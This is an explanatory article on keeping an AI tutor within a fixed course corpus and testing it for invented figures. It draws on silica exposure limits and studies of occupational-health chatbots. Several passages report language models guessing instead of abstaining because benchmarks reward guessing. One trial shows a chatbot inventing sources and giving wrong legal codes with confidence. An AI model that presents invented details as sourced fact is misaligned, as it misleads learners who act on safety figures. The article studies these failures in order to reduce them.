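# Keeping an AI Tutor Within a Fixed Curriculum and Testing It for Invented Facts, Figures and Specifications

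## What a curriculum-bound tutor is and what counts as an invented detail

A curriculum-bound tutor is an AI program that answers learners' questions about a course and may take its answers only from a fixed, approved set of course documents, called the corpus. Universities, training companies and employers build such tutors on language models, the kind of software behind ChatGPT and Gemini. A language model has a great deal of general knowledge from its training, and the builder wants to keep that knowledge out of the answers, or at least out of their facts and figures. This is difficult because a tutor with a sound textbook can still state a drug dose, a clause number or a workplace dust limit that appears nowhere in the textbook, in a sentence that looks just like the ones around it.

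### From question to answer

A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. The model calculates a probability for every token that might come next. The software picks one of the likely ones, adds it to the text and repeats the calculation until the answer is complete. *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (Kalai and Vempala, 2023) describes a language model as simply a probability distribution over sequences of tokens. That description includes no step for looking up a fact. For example, if the training text often continued "The exposure limit for silica dust is" with "50", then "50" gets a high probability. But "100" and "0.1" get some probability too, and the sentence is equally fluent whichever number the software picks.

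Retrieval-augmented generation (RAG) adds a search before this process. Before the course opens, the builder divides the documents into passages short enough to store and retrieve as single units. When a learner asks a question, the system finds the few passages that match it best and places them in the model's input with the question, usually with an instruction to answer from them alone. The model still generates its answer token by token, but its input now includes the relevant course passages, so a figure in them becomes a very likely continuation. The intended result, called grounding, is that the tutor's statements depend on the corpus and not on what the model retained from training.

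*On-Premises Multi-Course RAG Tutoring for Business Education* (Shapiro and Lindemann, 2026) describes a working example called CourseChat, a pilot at the University of Lethbridge's business school. It covers six courses, each with its own collection of documents. Answers include citations, and clicking one opens the excerpt behind it. If the search finds no good enough passage in the module the student has open, the system may widen the search to the rest of that course, but never to another course. If it still finds nothing, it responds with an abstention, a reply that tells the student the course material does not settle the question.

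Retrieval adds text to the model's input but doesn't remove what the model learned in training, so the model can still use that to fill gaps in the passages. Shapiro and Lindemann therefore treat a working citation and a faithful answer as separate things to check, since an answer can include a valid link to a textbook passage and still misread the passage's conditions. They also point out that a bad reply may have little to do with the model, because the system may have lost track of the conversation, the passage may be missing, or a relevance filter may have removed it.

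### Why a school wants one source

Students at Lethbridge already had Copilot and Gemini from the university, and many also used ChatGPT, so another general assistant would have added little. The school lacked a tutor that kept to the assigned readings and sent students back to them, which a general assistant cannot easily do.

Shared qualifications are a stronger reason to keep a tutor within a curriculum. OHTA, the Occupational Hygiene Training Association, publishes free student manuals, approves training providers around the world and examines their students with online multiple-choice papers in several languages. Two learners in different countries should get the same answer to the same question. A tutor that answered from general knowledge might give them different figures, both defensible, and lead one of them to choose the wrong answer in the exam.

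An approved document also has an owner and an edition. When a figure changes, someone can correct one page, and the tutor will retrieve the corrected page the next day without retraining. It matters a good deal that a named person has checked the page when a wrong number could lead someone to choose the wrong respirator.

### A running example: silica dust

Respirable crystalline silica is the very fine part of the dust from quartz and two related minerals, cristobalite and tridymite. It reaches the deep lung and causes silicosis, a scarring disease. Regulators and professional bodies publish exposure limits for it, that is, maximum levels in workplace air. Suppose that a course manual for American learners contains this passage and nothing else on the subject:

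> OSHA's permissible exposure limit for respirable crystalline silica is 50 µg/m³, and the action level is 25 µg/m³, both as 8-hour time-weighted averages.

OSHA is the Occupational Safety and Health Administration, the US federal regulator, and an action level is a lower threshold at which some of the employer's duties begin. Both figures are current. OSHA's regulation, *Respirable crystalline silica*, gives the limit, and its questions and answers, *Silica, Crystalline*, give the action level. But a learner might also ask about other bodies.

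| Issuing body | Standing | Limit as published | Same limit in µg/m³ | Averaging time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OSHA | US legal limit | 50 µg/m³ | 50 | 8 hours |
| NIOSH, the US research institute for workplace health | recommendation | 0.05 mg/m³ | 50 | up to 10 hours |
| ACGIH, a US professional association of industrial hygienists | recommendation | 0.025 mg/m³ | 25 | 8 hours |
| HSE, the regulator for Great Britain | British legal limit | 0.1 mg/m³ | 100 | 8 hours |

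The British limit is four times the ACGIH value. OSHA and NIOSH set the same concentration in different units, but their limits differ in averaging time and legal force. A figure such as "0.05" therefore means little without the issuing body, unit, averaging time and edition.

NIOSH's value is in its *Silica, crystalline (as respirable dust)*, and OSHA's chemical data table adds the 10-hour basis. The same table gives the ACGIH value, dated 2009. ACGIH holds the copyright in its limits, and anyone who wants to reproduce them must ask permission, according to OSHA's *Permissible Exposure Limits*. A course may well omit the ACGIH values for that reason alone, but learners will still ask for them.

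HSE publishes the British limits in *EH40/2005 Workplace exposure limits* (2020). In an addendum to an earlier printing, it recorded a July 2006 decision to cut the silica limit from 0.3 to 0.1 mg/m³. The 2020 edition revised the silica entry, but HSE does not list silica among the substances whose limits it reduced that year. HSE later told the magazine *Hazards* that the limit would stay at 0.1 mg/m³, and the trade site HASpod (2023) confirms that the limit applies over 8 hours.

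American mines have their own regulator, the Mine Safety and Health Administration (MSHA). Occupational Health & Safety's *MSHA Proposes Changes to 2024 Silica Dust Rule for Mines* (2026) reports that in November 2026 the agency proposed changing the rule's medical surveillance and exposure monitoring requirements while leaving the exposure limit and action level unchanged. A course page on mining could therefore go out of date even if its figures for the limit and action level were still correct.

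Exposure limits come in several kinds, and a tutor that mixes them up can be badly wrong with a real number. A time-weighted average (TWA) spreads a worker's exposure over the shift. For a shift with concentrations C₁, C₂ and so on, lasting t₁, t₂ and so on in hours, the 8-hour figure is

TWA = (C₁t₁ + C₂t₂ + …) / 8

A stonemason who spends four hours at 80 µg/m³ and four at 10 µg/m³ has a TWA of (320 + 40) / 8 = 45 µg/m³. That is under OSHA's limit of 50 µg/m³, although the air was well above that level for half the day. The *TLV Chemical Substances Introduction* describes ACGIH's own TWA as a level to which the association believes nearly all workers may be exposed, day after day for a working lifetime, without harm.

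A short-term exposure limit caps average exposure over a much shorter period, for substances that do harm quickly. *EH40/2005 Workplace exposure limits*, from HSE, sets that period at 15 minutes. For petroleum asphalt fumes, it allows an average of 5 mg/m³ over eight hours and 10 mg/m³ over 15 minutes. A ceiling is stricter, because exposure should not exceed it even for a moment. OSHA's chemical data table lists neither kind of limit for silica. The short-term and ceiling cells are blank for OSHA, NIOSH and ACGIH.

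"Immediately dangerous to life or health" (IDLH) is the concentration at which a worker could die, suffer lasting injury or be unable to escape. Safety staff use it to choose breathing apparatus for emergencies, not to set limits for daily exposure. NIOSH sets it at 50 mg/m³ for quartz and at 25 mg/m³ for cristobalite and tridymite. OSHA's daily limit is also 50, but in µg/m³, so the IDLH for quartz is a thousand times larger.

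### Whether a detail is supported and whether it is true

Someone who checks a tutor's answer can ask whether the corpus supports it or whether it is true. People often treat these as the same question because in a good course they usually give the same result. But an answer can be true without being supported by the corpus, or supported by the corpus and still false.

| | True | False |
|---|---|---|
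| **The corpus supports it** | OSHA's limit is 50 µg/m³ as an 8-hour average | An outdated formula, which the course author copied into the manual and the tutor repeats |
| **The corpus does not support it** | The British limit is 0.1 mg/m³ | OSHA's short-term limit is 150 µg/m³ over 15 minutes |

A detail is a specific fact, figure or specification. It is supported if the corpus states or implies it, and invented if the tutor presents it as coming from the corpus when the corpus doesn't support it. Both statements in the bottom row are therefore invented, even though the one about Britain is correct.

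The British limit counts as an invented detail, even though it is correct and the learner asked for it, because it does not appear in the passage. The model produced it from its training, by the same process that produced the imaginary short-term limit. A checker who passes the first and fails the second is rewarding the tutor for happening to be right. The learner is in a worse position than the checker, since the manual offers no way to tell the two statements apart. The definition also requires that the tutor present the detail "as if it came from the source". If the tutor had said that the course does not cover British limits and offered 0.1 mg/m³ as outside knowledge, it would have invented nothing, though it might still have broken the school's rule about keeping to the corpus.

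A tutor can also faithfully repeat an error that is already in the manual. NIOSH's *Silica, crystalline (as respirable dust)* (May 1994) lists the "current" OSHA limit for respirable quartz as 10 mg/m³ divided by (% silica + 2). For pure quartz dust, this is 10 / 102, or about 0.098 mg/m³, nearly twice today's limit. If a course author pasted that page into the manual, a perfectly grounded tutor would teach the old limit. The error is also easy to miss, because OSHA still refers readers to the old table for any operations where the newer limit is not in effect. The remedy is to correct the manual, since changing the model or its instructions would not help. A test that compares answers only with the corpus would not find the error.

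A detail that follows from the source is not invented. If the manual gives 0.05 mg/m³, a tutor that answers 50 µg/m³ has only converted the unit. But a calculation that seems to follow from the source can still give a wrong figure. For each class of respirator, the NIOSH silica page lists an assigned protection factor, the factor by which it should cut the wearer's exposure, and a maximum concentration for its use. For factors of 10, 25 and 50, the maximums are 0.5, 1.25 and 2.5 mg/m³, each equal to the factor times NIOSH's limit of 0.05 mg/m³. A tutor might reasonably extend the pattern to the next class, which has a factor of 1,000, and answer 50 mg/m³. That is twice NIOSH's maximum for the class, which is 25 mg/m³, the lower of the two IDLH values.

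### Why models fill gaps

When the passages do not contain the answer, the tutor should abstain. Language models tend to give a specific answer anyway, and researchers call the plausible but false ones hallucinations. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, asked a leading open model for Kalai's birthday and told it to answer only if it knew. In three attempts, it gave three different dates, all wrong.

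Part of their explanation concerns pretraining, the first stage, in which a model learns to imitate a huge body of text. They compare generating a statement with an easier task, sorting statements into valid ones and errors. A model that cannot sort well cannot generate well either, and they prove a bound:

error rate ≥ 2 × (sorting error rate) − |V| / |E| − δ

Here |V| and |E| are the numbers of valid and erroneous statements, and δ measures how poorly the model's probabilities match the training text, which they argue is usually a small mismatch after pretraining. A birthday has one right date and 364 wrong ones, so |V| / |E| is also small. If the training text holds no clue to the date, sorting right dates from wrong ones is little better than a coin toss, and the lower bound on the error rate approaches one. In a related result, if a fifth of the birthdays in the training text appear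 exactly once, one should expect the model to get at least a fifth of birthdays wrong after pretraining. By the same reasoning, the model should be more likely to misstate a rating that appears in a single equipment manual than OSHA's silica limit, which many websites repeat.

Later training could teach a model to say "I don't know", but Kalai and colleagues argue that it often fails to because of how developers score models. Most benchmarks award one point for a right answer and nothing for either a wrong answer or "I don't know". If a model can answer 60 questions out of 100 and has a one-in-ten chance of guessing each of the others correctly, it scores 60 by abstaining on those 40 and can expect 64 by guessing. Developers who tune their models to score well on these benchmarks therefore reward guessing. If each wrong answer lost a point, the guesser's expected score would fall to 28, while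 the abstainer would still score 60.

"Why Language Models Hallucinate" presents its analysis as covering models that search and retrieve. That seems right for the case that matters most here, when the search returns nothing useful and the model is like an exam candidate who doesn't know the answer. But not every model has to bluff. The paper's lower bound on errors applies to models fresh from pretraining, and a model that always abstained would never hallucinate.

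Current measurements show that leading models differ enormously in how often they guess. The testing firm Artificial Analysis runs a benchmark, AA-Omniscience, that subtracts wrong answers from right ones and does not penalise abstention. At the benchmark's launch, Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience* (2025) reported that all but three models were more likely to hallucinate than to answer correctly. Models have since learned much more, and in Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1* the leader, Claude Fable 5.2, answers 79% of a harder set of questions correctly. To show what a model does when it lacks the answer, the firm also publishes a "hallucination rate", which is the number of wrong answers divided by the total of wrong answers, partial answers and abstentions.

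Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1* (2026) put that rate in late October 2026 at 50% for both Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra at maximum effort, 11% for Gemini 4 Carbon at high effort and 4% for Gemini 4 Argon. Three weeks later, the firm's *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026) reported 59% for OpenAI's newer GPT-6.2 Astra and 55% for the cheaper GPT-6.2 Sol. GPT-6.2 Astra ranked second of all models in factual accuracy, so greater knowledge had not lowered the rate. The effort setting also matters, since Gemini 4 Carbon's rate falls from 11% at high effort to 4% at medium effort.

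These percentages are easy to misread because they exclude every question the model answered correctly. Gemini 4 Carbon answered 58% correctly, so its 11% is a share of the remaining 42%, or about 5% of all questions. For Claude Opus 5.5, the published scores imply that about 65% of all answers were right and 17% were wrong. It answered more questions correctly than Carbon but also made over three times as many false statements. For a tutor that is supposed to take its facts from a manual, the extra knowledge is of little use and the extra false statements could be harmful.

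AA-Omniscience measures what a model remembers and how it behaves when memory fails. It does not test grounding, because its 3,000 questions come with no documents and no search tool, according to Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking*. A model with a rate of 59% might still accurately copy a limit from a passage that a model with a rate of 4% misreads. The figures are most relevant when the search finds nothing, because then only the model's own tendency and any instructions and checks the builder has added can keep a made-up number from reaching the learner.

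## The forms invented details take in occupational health and other specialist subjects

In specialist subjects, most invented details are plausible, and many are real figures in the wrong place. AIHA, a US association for occupational health and safety professionals, defines hallucinations in *Using AI to Enhance OEHS* (2025) as outputs that are "nonsensical or altogether inaccurate". Anyone who used that definition to check a tutor's answers would look for nonsense and find very little.

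The table below sorts invented details into eight forms. Most of the examples assume that the learner is using the American silica manual from the previous section. Two come from published tests. *ChatGPT in Occupational Medicine* (Padovan, Cosci and colleagues, 2024) recorded the example about Italian law. *SALUS IQ* (Jacobs and Ayvazov, 2025) used the one about an insulated tool as a wrong option in a multiple-choice test.

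| Form | What the tutor tells the learner | What is correct |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong number | OSHA's action level is 30 µg/m³ | It is 25 µg/m³ |
| Right number, wrong body | OSHA's limit is 25 µg/m³ | OSHA's limit is 50 µg/m³, and 25 is ACGIH's |
| Wrong unit or averaging time | OSHA's limit is 50 µg/m³ over 15 minutes | The average is over 8 hours |
| Value from another country | The legal limit is 0.1 mg/m³ | That is the British limit, twice OSHA's |
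| Nonexistent clause, standard or reference | Title X of Italy's safety law sets criteria for assessing hyperbaric and microclimate risks | No title of the law does |
| Invented equipment rating | Michigan requires a test of a fibreglass live-line tool at 100,000 volts per foot for 5 minutes | The test is at 75,000 volts per foot for 1 minute |
| Qualified statement made flat | Exposure below ACGIH's limit harms no one | ACGIH believes that it does not harm nearly all workers |
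| General knowledge in place of the course's rule | At 30 µg/m³ the employer need do nothing, because exposure is under the limit | Some of the employer's duties begin at 25 µg/m³ |

### How each form looks to a reader

A wrong number is very hard to catch without opening the cited passage, though the format is occasionally a clue. An appendix to *ChatGPT in Occupational Medicine* includes a question about the class in which Italian law places the hepatitis B virus. The chatbot answered "class D (high risk)", but the correct answer is class 3. A learner who had seen the list might notice the letter, but the format would not have exposed a wrong answer of "class 2".

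Unit errors are often large enough to notice. Someone who works with dust samples will probably realise that 50 mg/m³ cannot be a daily limit for silica. A wrong averaging time looks normal but can be dangerous. A tutor that presented the British 15-minute limit for asphalt fumes as an 8-hour limit would double the allowed daily exposure.

A search easily exposes a nonexistent clause, but the reader has to suspect it first. In the Title X example, the physicians asked which title of the law sets the criteria for hyperbaric and microclimate risks. The question had a false premise, because no title does, although Title VIII deals with physical agents in general. The chatbot gave a title number and a heading, "Work in Hyperbaric Environments and Risk from Microclimate", which is so specific that few learners would doubt it.

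A real clause with invented contents is harder to catch. *ChatGPT-4 vs. Google Bard* (2025), a follow-up study from the same university, includes a question about what Annex LI of the law covers. GPT-4 answered health surveillance and Google's Bard answered portable work equipment, and both were wrong. A reader who checked only that the annex exists would miss these errors.

An invented equipment rating is similarly hard for a reader to catch. Many learners have at least a rough idea of a common exposure limit, but hardly anyone remembers the test voltage of a particular tool. The only useful check is to look up the figure in the manual or rule.

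Figures credited to the wrong body or taken from another country can pass a check. A learner who searches online for silica and "25 µg/m³" will find many sources that confirm the figure. In the running example, it also appears in the course manual next to OSHA's name, as the action level. Someone who skims the cited passage will see the right number and organisation and move on. The unit sometimes shows that a value is foreign, because HSE publishes the British limit in mg/m³ and the American manual uses µg/m³, but this clue is lost if the tutor converts the unit.

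Flattened statements and general knowledge are probably the hardest to spot, since there may be no wrong figure to find. The sentence about ACGIH's limit is wrong because it leaves out "nearly all" and "believes", and readers rarely notice missing words. General knowledge may be true and still answer a different question. In the follow-up study, a physician's question was "What is the NIOSH index?" GPT-4 replied that this was not a specific term and went on to describe NIOSH, the American institute, and its certification of respirators. In a course on manual handling, the term means the lifting index, which compares the weight of a load with a recommended weight. The study lists the reply among its incorrect definitions, but a learner who didn't know the term might have missed the error, because the reply was fluent and described a real institute.

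### Tests in which the chatbot had the law or standard

Padovan and colleagues ran an early test in occupational medicine with a design close to a course tutor's. Twelve physicians, eight of them still in specialist training, wrote 433 questions with reference answers on Legislative Decree 81/08, Italy's main workplace safety law. In April 2023 the researchers put every question to two versions of a chatbot using GPT-3.5, the model then behind ChatGPT. One version received only the question and a short instruction, while the other also received passages of the decree selected by a search. The physicians then marked both chatbot answers and the human reference answer from 1 to 5 without knowing which was which, and nobody marked questions from their own group.

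The physicians' answers averaged 4.04 for accuracy, compared with 3.63 for ChatGPT with passages and 3.09 for ChatGPT alone. (The paper's text gives 3.36 instead of the table's 3.63, apparently because two digits were transposed.) ChatGPT with passages scored 3.62 for completeness, which was not statistically significantly different from the physicians' 3.66. Retrieval had made ChatGPT's answers about as complete as the physicians' but not as accurate. This is a problem in a tutor because learners tend to trust an answer that covers everything they asked.

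Padovan and colleagues then asked the markers what was wrong with the answers that had scored 2 or less. The most common complaint was wrong content, followed by off-topic answers. The researchers traced most of the errors to the search, which had given the model the wrong part of the decree. The system also handled acronyms and Roman numerals poorly, a serious weakness because the decree numbers its titles and annexes in Roman numerals. The instructions may have contributed too, since they directed the model to use the decree and the passages but didn't cover what to do if the passages lacked the answer.

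The follow-up used the same 433 questions in August 2023. It compared GPT-4, again given passages from the decree, with Bard, which had internet access but received no passages. The researchers excluded the work of two markers who had averaged less than a minute per question. That left 954 assessments of each system, or roughly two per answer.

| Fault | GPT-4 with passages | Bard |
|---|---|---|
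| Partly or wholly wrong content | 15.8% | 28.7% |
| Wrong definition | 6.6% | 12.8% |
| Wrong context | 6.3% | 16.8% |
| No answer | 2.9% | 4.4% |
| Internal contradiction | 0.9% | 1.5% |

These are shares of assessments, and one answer could have several faults, so the rows can't be added to get an overall error rate. They also don't measure how often the models invented details. *ChatGPT-4 vs. Google Bard* counts as a content error GPT-4's statement that the decree sets no precise weight limit for lifting by one person. If that is a mistake, the model more likely missed something than made something up.

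GPT-4's average accuracy with passages was 3.67, only slightly higher than the 3.63 in the table for GPT-3.5. The two rounds of marking were separate, so this is weak evidence, but it fits the earlier finding that the search was the main problem, which a better model would not fix. Bard scored higher than GPT-4 on manual handling and physical hazards. The researchers speculate that it found threshold values online. A curriculum-bound tutor could not use values found that way, even if they were accurate.

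In *How Good Are Chatbots at Summarizing OEHS Regulations?*, written for AIHA, Rutkowski (2024) described a test in which the risk scientist Benjamin Roberts and colleagues gave chatbots the complete US OSHA standards on noise and silica as PDF files. Four reviewers graded the answers on a four-point scale. ChatGPT, running GPT-3.5, averaged 3.64 on silica and 3.15 on noise, while versions of Meta's Llama scored 2 to 2.86 on silica and 1.67 to 2.27 on noise. Asked how long employees can be exposed to noise of 95 decibels, ChatGPT wrote a long reply that never gave the answer, which is four hours.

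That reply was useless, but it contained no invented limit that a learner might act on. An average grade hides this difference because a reviewer can mark down an evasive answer and a false figure by the same amount. Roberts was more worried about confidence, and told the AIHA audience that chatbots often present answers with more certainty than they deserve and that someone who didn't know the regulations could easily believe them.

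### A chatbot without the rulebook

A German trial shows what can happen when people rely on a model's recall of a national rule. For *Comparison of ChatGPT and Internet Research for Clinical Research and Decision-Making*, Weuthen, Otte and colleagues (2025) recruited 36 medical students and 20 physicians to work on up to three cases of occupational lung disease, based on real patients. They randomly assigned 27 participants to a chat window running GPT-4 Turbo without access to any documents, and 29 to their usual tools, mostly Google and medical websites. The trial ran from March to May 2024.

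The chatbot helped with general medical knowledge. When asked to name three hazardous substances that can damage the lining of the lungs, chatbot users got 2.5 right on average, and people doing their own research got 1.8. The chatbot was much less help where the answer depended on German law. The first patient was a gardener with signs of past asbestos exposure, and the correct decision was to report a suspected occupational disease to the authorities. Of the 19 people doing their own research, 14 (74%) decided to report it, compared with 7 of the 22 chatbot users (32%). The paper's text gives 67% and 33% because it divides both counts by the 21 people who answered correctly.

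The third patient was a dental technician with berylliosis, a lung disease caused by beryllium. German law lists recognised occupational diseases by number, and this one is 1110. Seven of 13 people doing their own research chose the right number, compared with one of 15 chatbot users. The chatbot regularly told users that none of the five options was correct. It proposed 4103 or 4104 instead, which are on the list but belong to diseases caused by asbestos. It also invented sources. Its instructions were to check its information for accuracy and explain any uncertainty.

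Weuthen and colleagues also asked participants to grade their own knowledge of occupational medicine before and after, on the German school scale, where 1 is best. Among those who finished, the chatbot users' average improved from 3.9 to 3.4, while the other participants' average improved from 3.5 to 3.4. So the group that did worse on the legal questions reported a larger gain in knowledge. The trial was small, and half the participants never reached the third case. The chatbot group also contained a larger share of students, which may explain part of the difference.

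GPT-3.5, Bard and GPT-4 Turbo are now several generations old, so their error rates can't be used to predict those of a tutor built today. More recent studies in occupational health have mostly addressed other questions. In *Application of large language models as decision support tools in occupational health*, Vella, Senia and colleagues (2026) compared Perplexity's Deep Research, an AI research tool, with an experienced occupational physician at an Italian company that builds electrical networks. Across eight job roles, the tool and the physician agreed on 93% of the hazards on average.

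The physician and the tool differed more on the medical checks for each role. For six of the eight roles, the physician included at least one check that the tool left out, such as an alcohol test for people who work at height, a drug test for drivers or a tetanus antibody test. Vella and colleagues attributed the differences to the interpretation of national rules and knowledge of the site. This resembles the last form in the table, in which a sensible general programme replaces the local rule. Vella and colleagues did not count invented details, so their study can't show whether these have become rarer.

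### Specifications and equipment ratings

The closest evidence on equipment ratings comes from a report that Jacobs and Ayvazov wrote for SALUS Safety, a company that sells an AI assistant for construction safety. Their test, SALUS-SafetyQA, has 1,023 multiple-choice questions, 324 of which ask for a specification. On those 324 questions, GPT-5 chose the right option 71.0% of the time, Claude 4.1 Opus 68.8%, Claude 4.5 Sonnet 64.2%, and the company's own system, SALUS IQ, 92.0%. The gap between GPT-5 and SALUS IQ was wider on questions from equipment manuals, where GPT-5 scored 61.9% and SALUS IQ 94.2%.

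The vendor's system, SALUS IQ, could search a large library of safety documents, while its rivals received only the question and the four options. The 21-point gap on specifications therefore mainly reflects the benefit of access to those documents. It does not show whether SALUS IQ would beat GPT-5 if both had the same passages, which a builder choosing a model for a tutor would need to know. Successors to all the rival models have also been released since October 2025.

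The multiple-choice format flatters every system in the test. Suppose that a model knows a share k of the answers and picks at random among four options for the rest. Its expected score is then

k + (1 − k) / 4

A score of 71.0% corresponds to a k of about 61%. This correction is rough, because models do not guess entirely at random. It still matters for tutoring, because a learner who asks for a test voltage doesn't give the tutor four options that include the right answer.

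The multiple-choice format also makes it difficult to say what the errors were. Jacobs and Ayvazov attribute 43% of the rival models' errors to hallucinated values and 31% to the substitution of general knowledge. But a model that picks a wrong option has not made up a value, because the value was already in the question. The wrong choices show that the models could not tell the right specification from a close alternative. That is a good reason to expect invented ratings in open answers, but it doesn't show how many there would be. The breakdown of SALUS IQ's own 61 errors is more useful to a builder. About two-thirds were retrieval failures, which agrees with what the Italian physicians found.

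### Why specialist figures are vulnerable

One reason is that specialist figures are rare in the text from which models learn. Kalai and colleagues' result about birthdays, described in the previous section, predicts more errors on facts that appear only once in training, and one test fits that prediction well. In *Evaluating Large Language Model Performance on International Maritime Dangerous Goods Code Compliance*, Thomas, Shum and colleagues (2026) questioned 13 models about the international code for shipping dangerous goods, and the models had to answer from memory. The code runs to hundreds of pages, and its publisher sells it instead of posting it free online. Most of the researchers work for NCB Hazcheck, a company that sells training and compliance services in this field.

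Part of the test asked for entries in the code's list of over 3,000 substances and articles. Averaged across all the models and settings, 74.3% of answers were right about a substance's main hazard class and 80.5% about whether it pollutes the sea. General chemistry and safety texts often include such facts. The average was 39.8% for the codes for where to put the cargo on the ship, and 18.4% for the group that determines which other cargo must be kept away from it. Thomas and colleagues think that these last two fields rarely appear in training text, although no developer publishes enough about its data to confirm this.

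The best model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, scored 95.8% on the multiple-choice questions, well above the researchers' estimate of 83.8% for human trainees. When it had to name the section of the code that contained the answer, it scored 36.8%. A tutor using such a model could therefore give a correct answer with an invented reference that sends the learner to the wrong section.

Access to text through web search raised three small models' scores on the list of substances by an average of 25 percentage points. GPT-5.4 Mini went from 32.2% to 81.9%. Specialised training did not have the same effect. LLaMarine, a model with extra training on maritime regulations, scored 35.7% on the multiple-choice questions, while a general model of the same size scored 36.3%. LLaMarine was built on a slightly older model, so the comparison isn't perfect, but it gives little reason to think that extra training can replace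 access to the document.

Models do much better where guidance is freely available and widely repeated. *A head-to-head comparison of the accuracy of commercially available large language models* tested them on infection control in health care, a subject on which the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention publishes its guidance openly. Reviewers found 98.9% of GPT-4's answers acceptable. Training data explains only part of the contrast with shipping, because "acceptable" is a looser standard than an exact match with a code.

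Near-identical values are a second source of error. The options in the full question about the live-line tool combined a service interval of one or two years with a test at 50,000, 75,000 or 100,000 volts per foot for one or five minutes. Every combination looks like a real specification, so a model that has learned the right one only weakly can easily produce another. The silica limits set by different bodies are similarly close together.

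A wrong exposure limit may also be one that was correct in an earlier edition. WorkSafeBC's *2026 New or Revised ACGIH Threshold Limit Values and B.C. Exposure Limits* (2026) explains that ACGIH issues new or revised values twice a year and that British Columbia generally ties its legal limits to them. The Government of Alberta (2026) describes its limits as reflecting ACGIH's 2006 values, with some exceptions. Learners in Vancouver and Calgary could therefore need different answers about the ACGIH-based limit for the same substance, and a model trained on both provinces' documents may give one province's limit for the other.

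The shipping code changes every two years, and for one year in each cycle the old and new editions are both valid. The next such year is 2027. Thomas and colleagues estimate that the current edition changed less than 0.5% of the one before it. A model that had learned only the older edition would therefore be right about almost every provision, and its outdated answers about the changed ones would look no different from its correct answers.

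## Preparing the course material and retrieving from it

A tutor that answers only from its corpus goes out of date when the corpus does. On 1 December 2026, Australia's model workplace safety regulations switched to a new list of exposure limits, which lowered the 8-hour average limit for carbon monoxide from 30 to 20 parts per million (ppm). A tutor still using the old list would have answered 30 ppm and cited its page correctly, and a learner who trusted it would have accepted a level 1.5 times the new limit.

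### Choosing the edition

Safe Work Australia, the national policy body that publishes the list of exposure limits, shows the old and new values side by side in *Changes to Workplace Exposure Limits* (2025). The limit for toluene, a common solvent, falls from 50 to 20 ppm, and its separate 15-minute limit of 150 ppm is removed. But the limit for n-hexane, another solvent, rises from 20 to 50 ppm, so a course author can't assume that old figures are always too high or always too low. OHS Reps' *WORKPLACE EXPOSURE LIMIT (WEL) CHANGES FROM DECEMBER*, written for workers' safety representatives, reports 177 substances with lower limits, 40 with higher limits and 31 with a limit for the first time.

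The review behind the new list identified 33 contaminants, including acrylamide and chromium VI compounds, that can cause cancer by damaging genes and have no practical safe level. These contaminants no longer have exposure limits, and employers must eliminate them, replace them with something safer or reduce the risk as far as is reasonably practicable. A tutor with the old list would still give learners "safe" limits for them.

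Safe Work Australia kept the old limits for silica and eight other chemicals, including benzene and formaldehyde, because most ministers did not support new ones. Testing a tutor only on silica would therefore not reveal that its limits for other chemicals were outdated.

The builder needs to record the date from which an edition applies as well as its publication date, because the newest edition is not always the one in force. The new list is dated July 2025, but employers had to comply with the old one until 30 November 2026. A course team that switched to the new list on publication would have taught the wrong limits for more than a year.

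The *Model Work Health and Safety (Workplace Exposure Limits) Amendment Regulations 2026* (Parliamentary Counsel's Committee, 2026) define an exposure limit as one in Safe Work Australia's online list "as in force or remade from time to time". A limit can therefore change without the regulations being amended, so whoever maintains the course material has to watch the list itself. They also have to check whether the relevant state or territory has adopted the model regulations, because they bind employers only where adopted.

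### From document to labelled passages

After choosing the documents, the builder has to turn them into text. In *A Multimodal Manufacturing Safety Chatbot*, Singh, Hamilton and colleagues (2025) describe a typical process. They extracted text directly from ordinary PDFs and used optical character recognition (software that reads text from images) for scanned ones. They then removed repeated headers and footers and split the documents into sections.

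Every one of these steps can damage a table. In Safe Work Australia's *Workplace exposure limits for airborne contaminants* (2025), each substance has six cells for values, with two units for each of three kinds of limit, and most of the cells are blank. Conversion to plain text can lose the blanks, leaving "20 23" for carbon monoxide and "1 3" for chlorine. Both pairs are in ppm and mg/m³, but the first is an 8-hour average and the second is a peak limit, which must never be exceeded. If a model treated both as 8-hour averages, its answers to learners would wrongly allow chlorine to go above 1 ppm for part of the shift.

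The comparison of old and new limits is even riskier as course material. Its row for carbon monoxide can turn into "30 20", with nothing to show that the 30 no longer applies. Such a document should stay out of the corpus, even though people find it useful.

Someone therefore has to compare every extracted table with the original page by eye. It is safer still to rewrite each row as a sentence, such as "Chlorine has a peak limit of 1 ppm and no 8-hour or 15-minute limit in this list." Removing repeated headers also needs care, because the lines that repeat on each page of the Australian list include the edition date and the column headings.

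Next, the builder splits the text into passages. Singh and colleagues split long documents at the chapters and subchapters listed in the table of contents. If a document had no usable table of contents and was longer than 3,000 words, they split it by length. They also raised the maximum passage size in their storage service from 800 to 4,000 tokens, because the service would otherwise have split the sections again.

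Splitting a document by length can separate lines that belong together. For example, the Australian limit for limestone dust is 10 mg/m³, marked with the letter "a". A note six pages earlier explains that "a" means the dust contains no asbestos and less than 1% crystalline silica. If the note ends up in a different passage, the tutor may tell a quarry worker that the limit is 10 mg/m³ regardless of silica content. The builder should copy the note into the limestone passage, along with the general rule, from another page, that dust limits apply to all the dust a person can inhale unless the entry specifies the finer respirable part.

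Each passage also needs a label, because the same words can mean different things in different countries. Until the end of November, a "workplace exposure standard" was a binding limit under Australia's model regulations. Across the Tasman Sea it is a guideline value. WorkSafe New Zealand's *WorkSafe releases practical guidance on workplace exposure standards* (2026) stresses that such standards "are not compulsory limits". A full label for the carbon monoxide passage might look like this:

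| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Issuer and country | Safe Work Australia, Australia |
| Standing | Legal limit where the state or territory has adopted the model regulations |
| Document and edition | Workplace exposure limits for airborne contaminants, July 2025 |
| Applies from | 1 December 2026 |
| Page | 17 |

Singh and colleagues put the source type, document, section title and page range into each file name, which makes an answer easy to trace. The label is more useful if the system also includes it with the passage in the model's input, because a passage such as "the limit is 20 ppm" doesn't identify the country the limit applies to.

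Finally, the builder should list what the corpus does not cover. For the American silica manual, the list would include the British limit, the ACGIH value and any short-term limit. The course team can use the list to see where learners will find gaps, and later to write test questions whose answers are known to be missing from the corpus.

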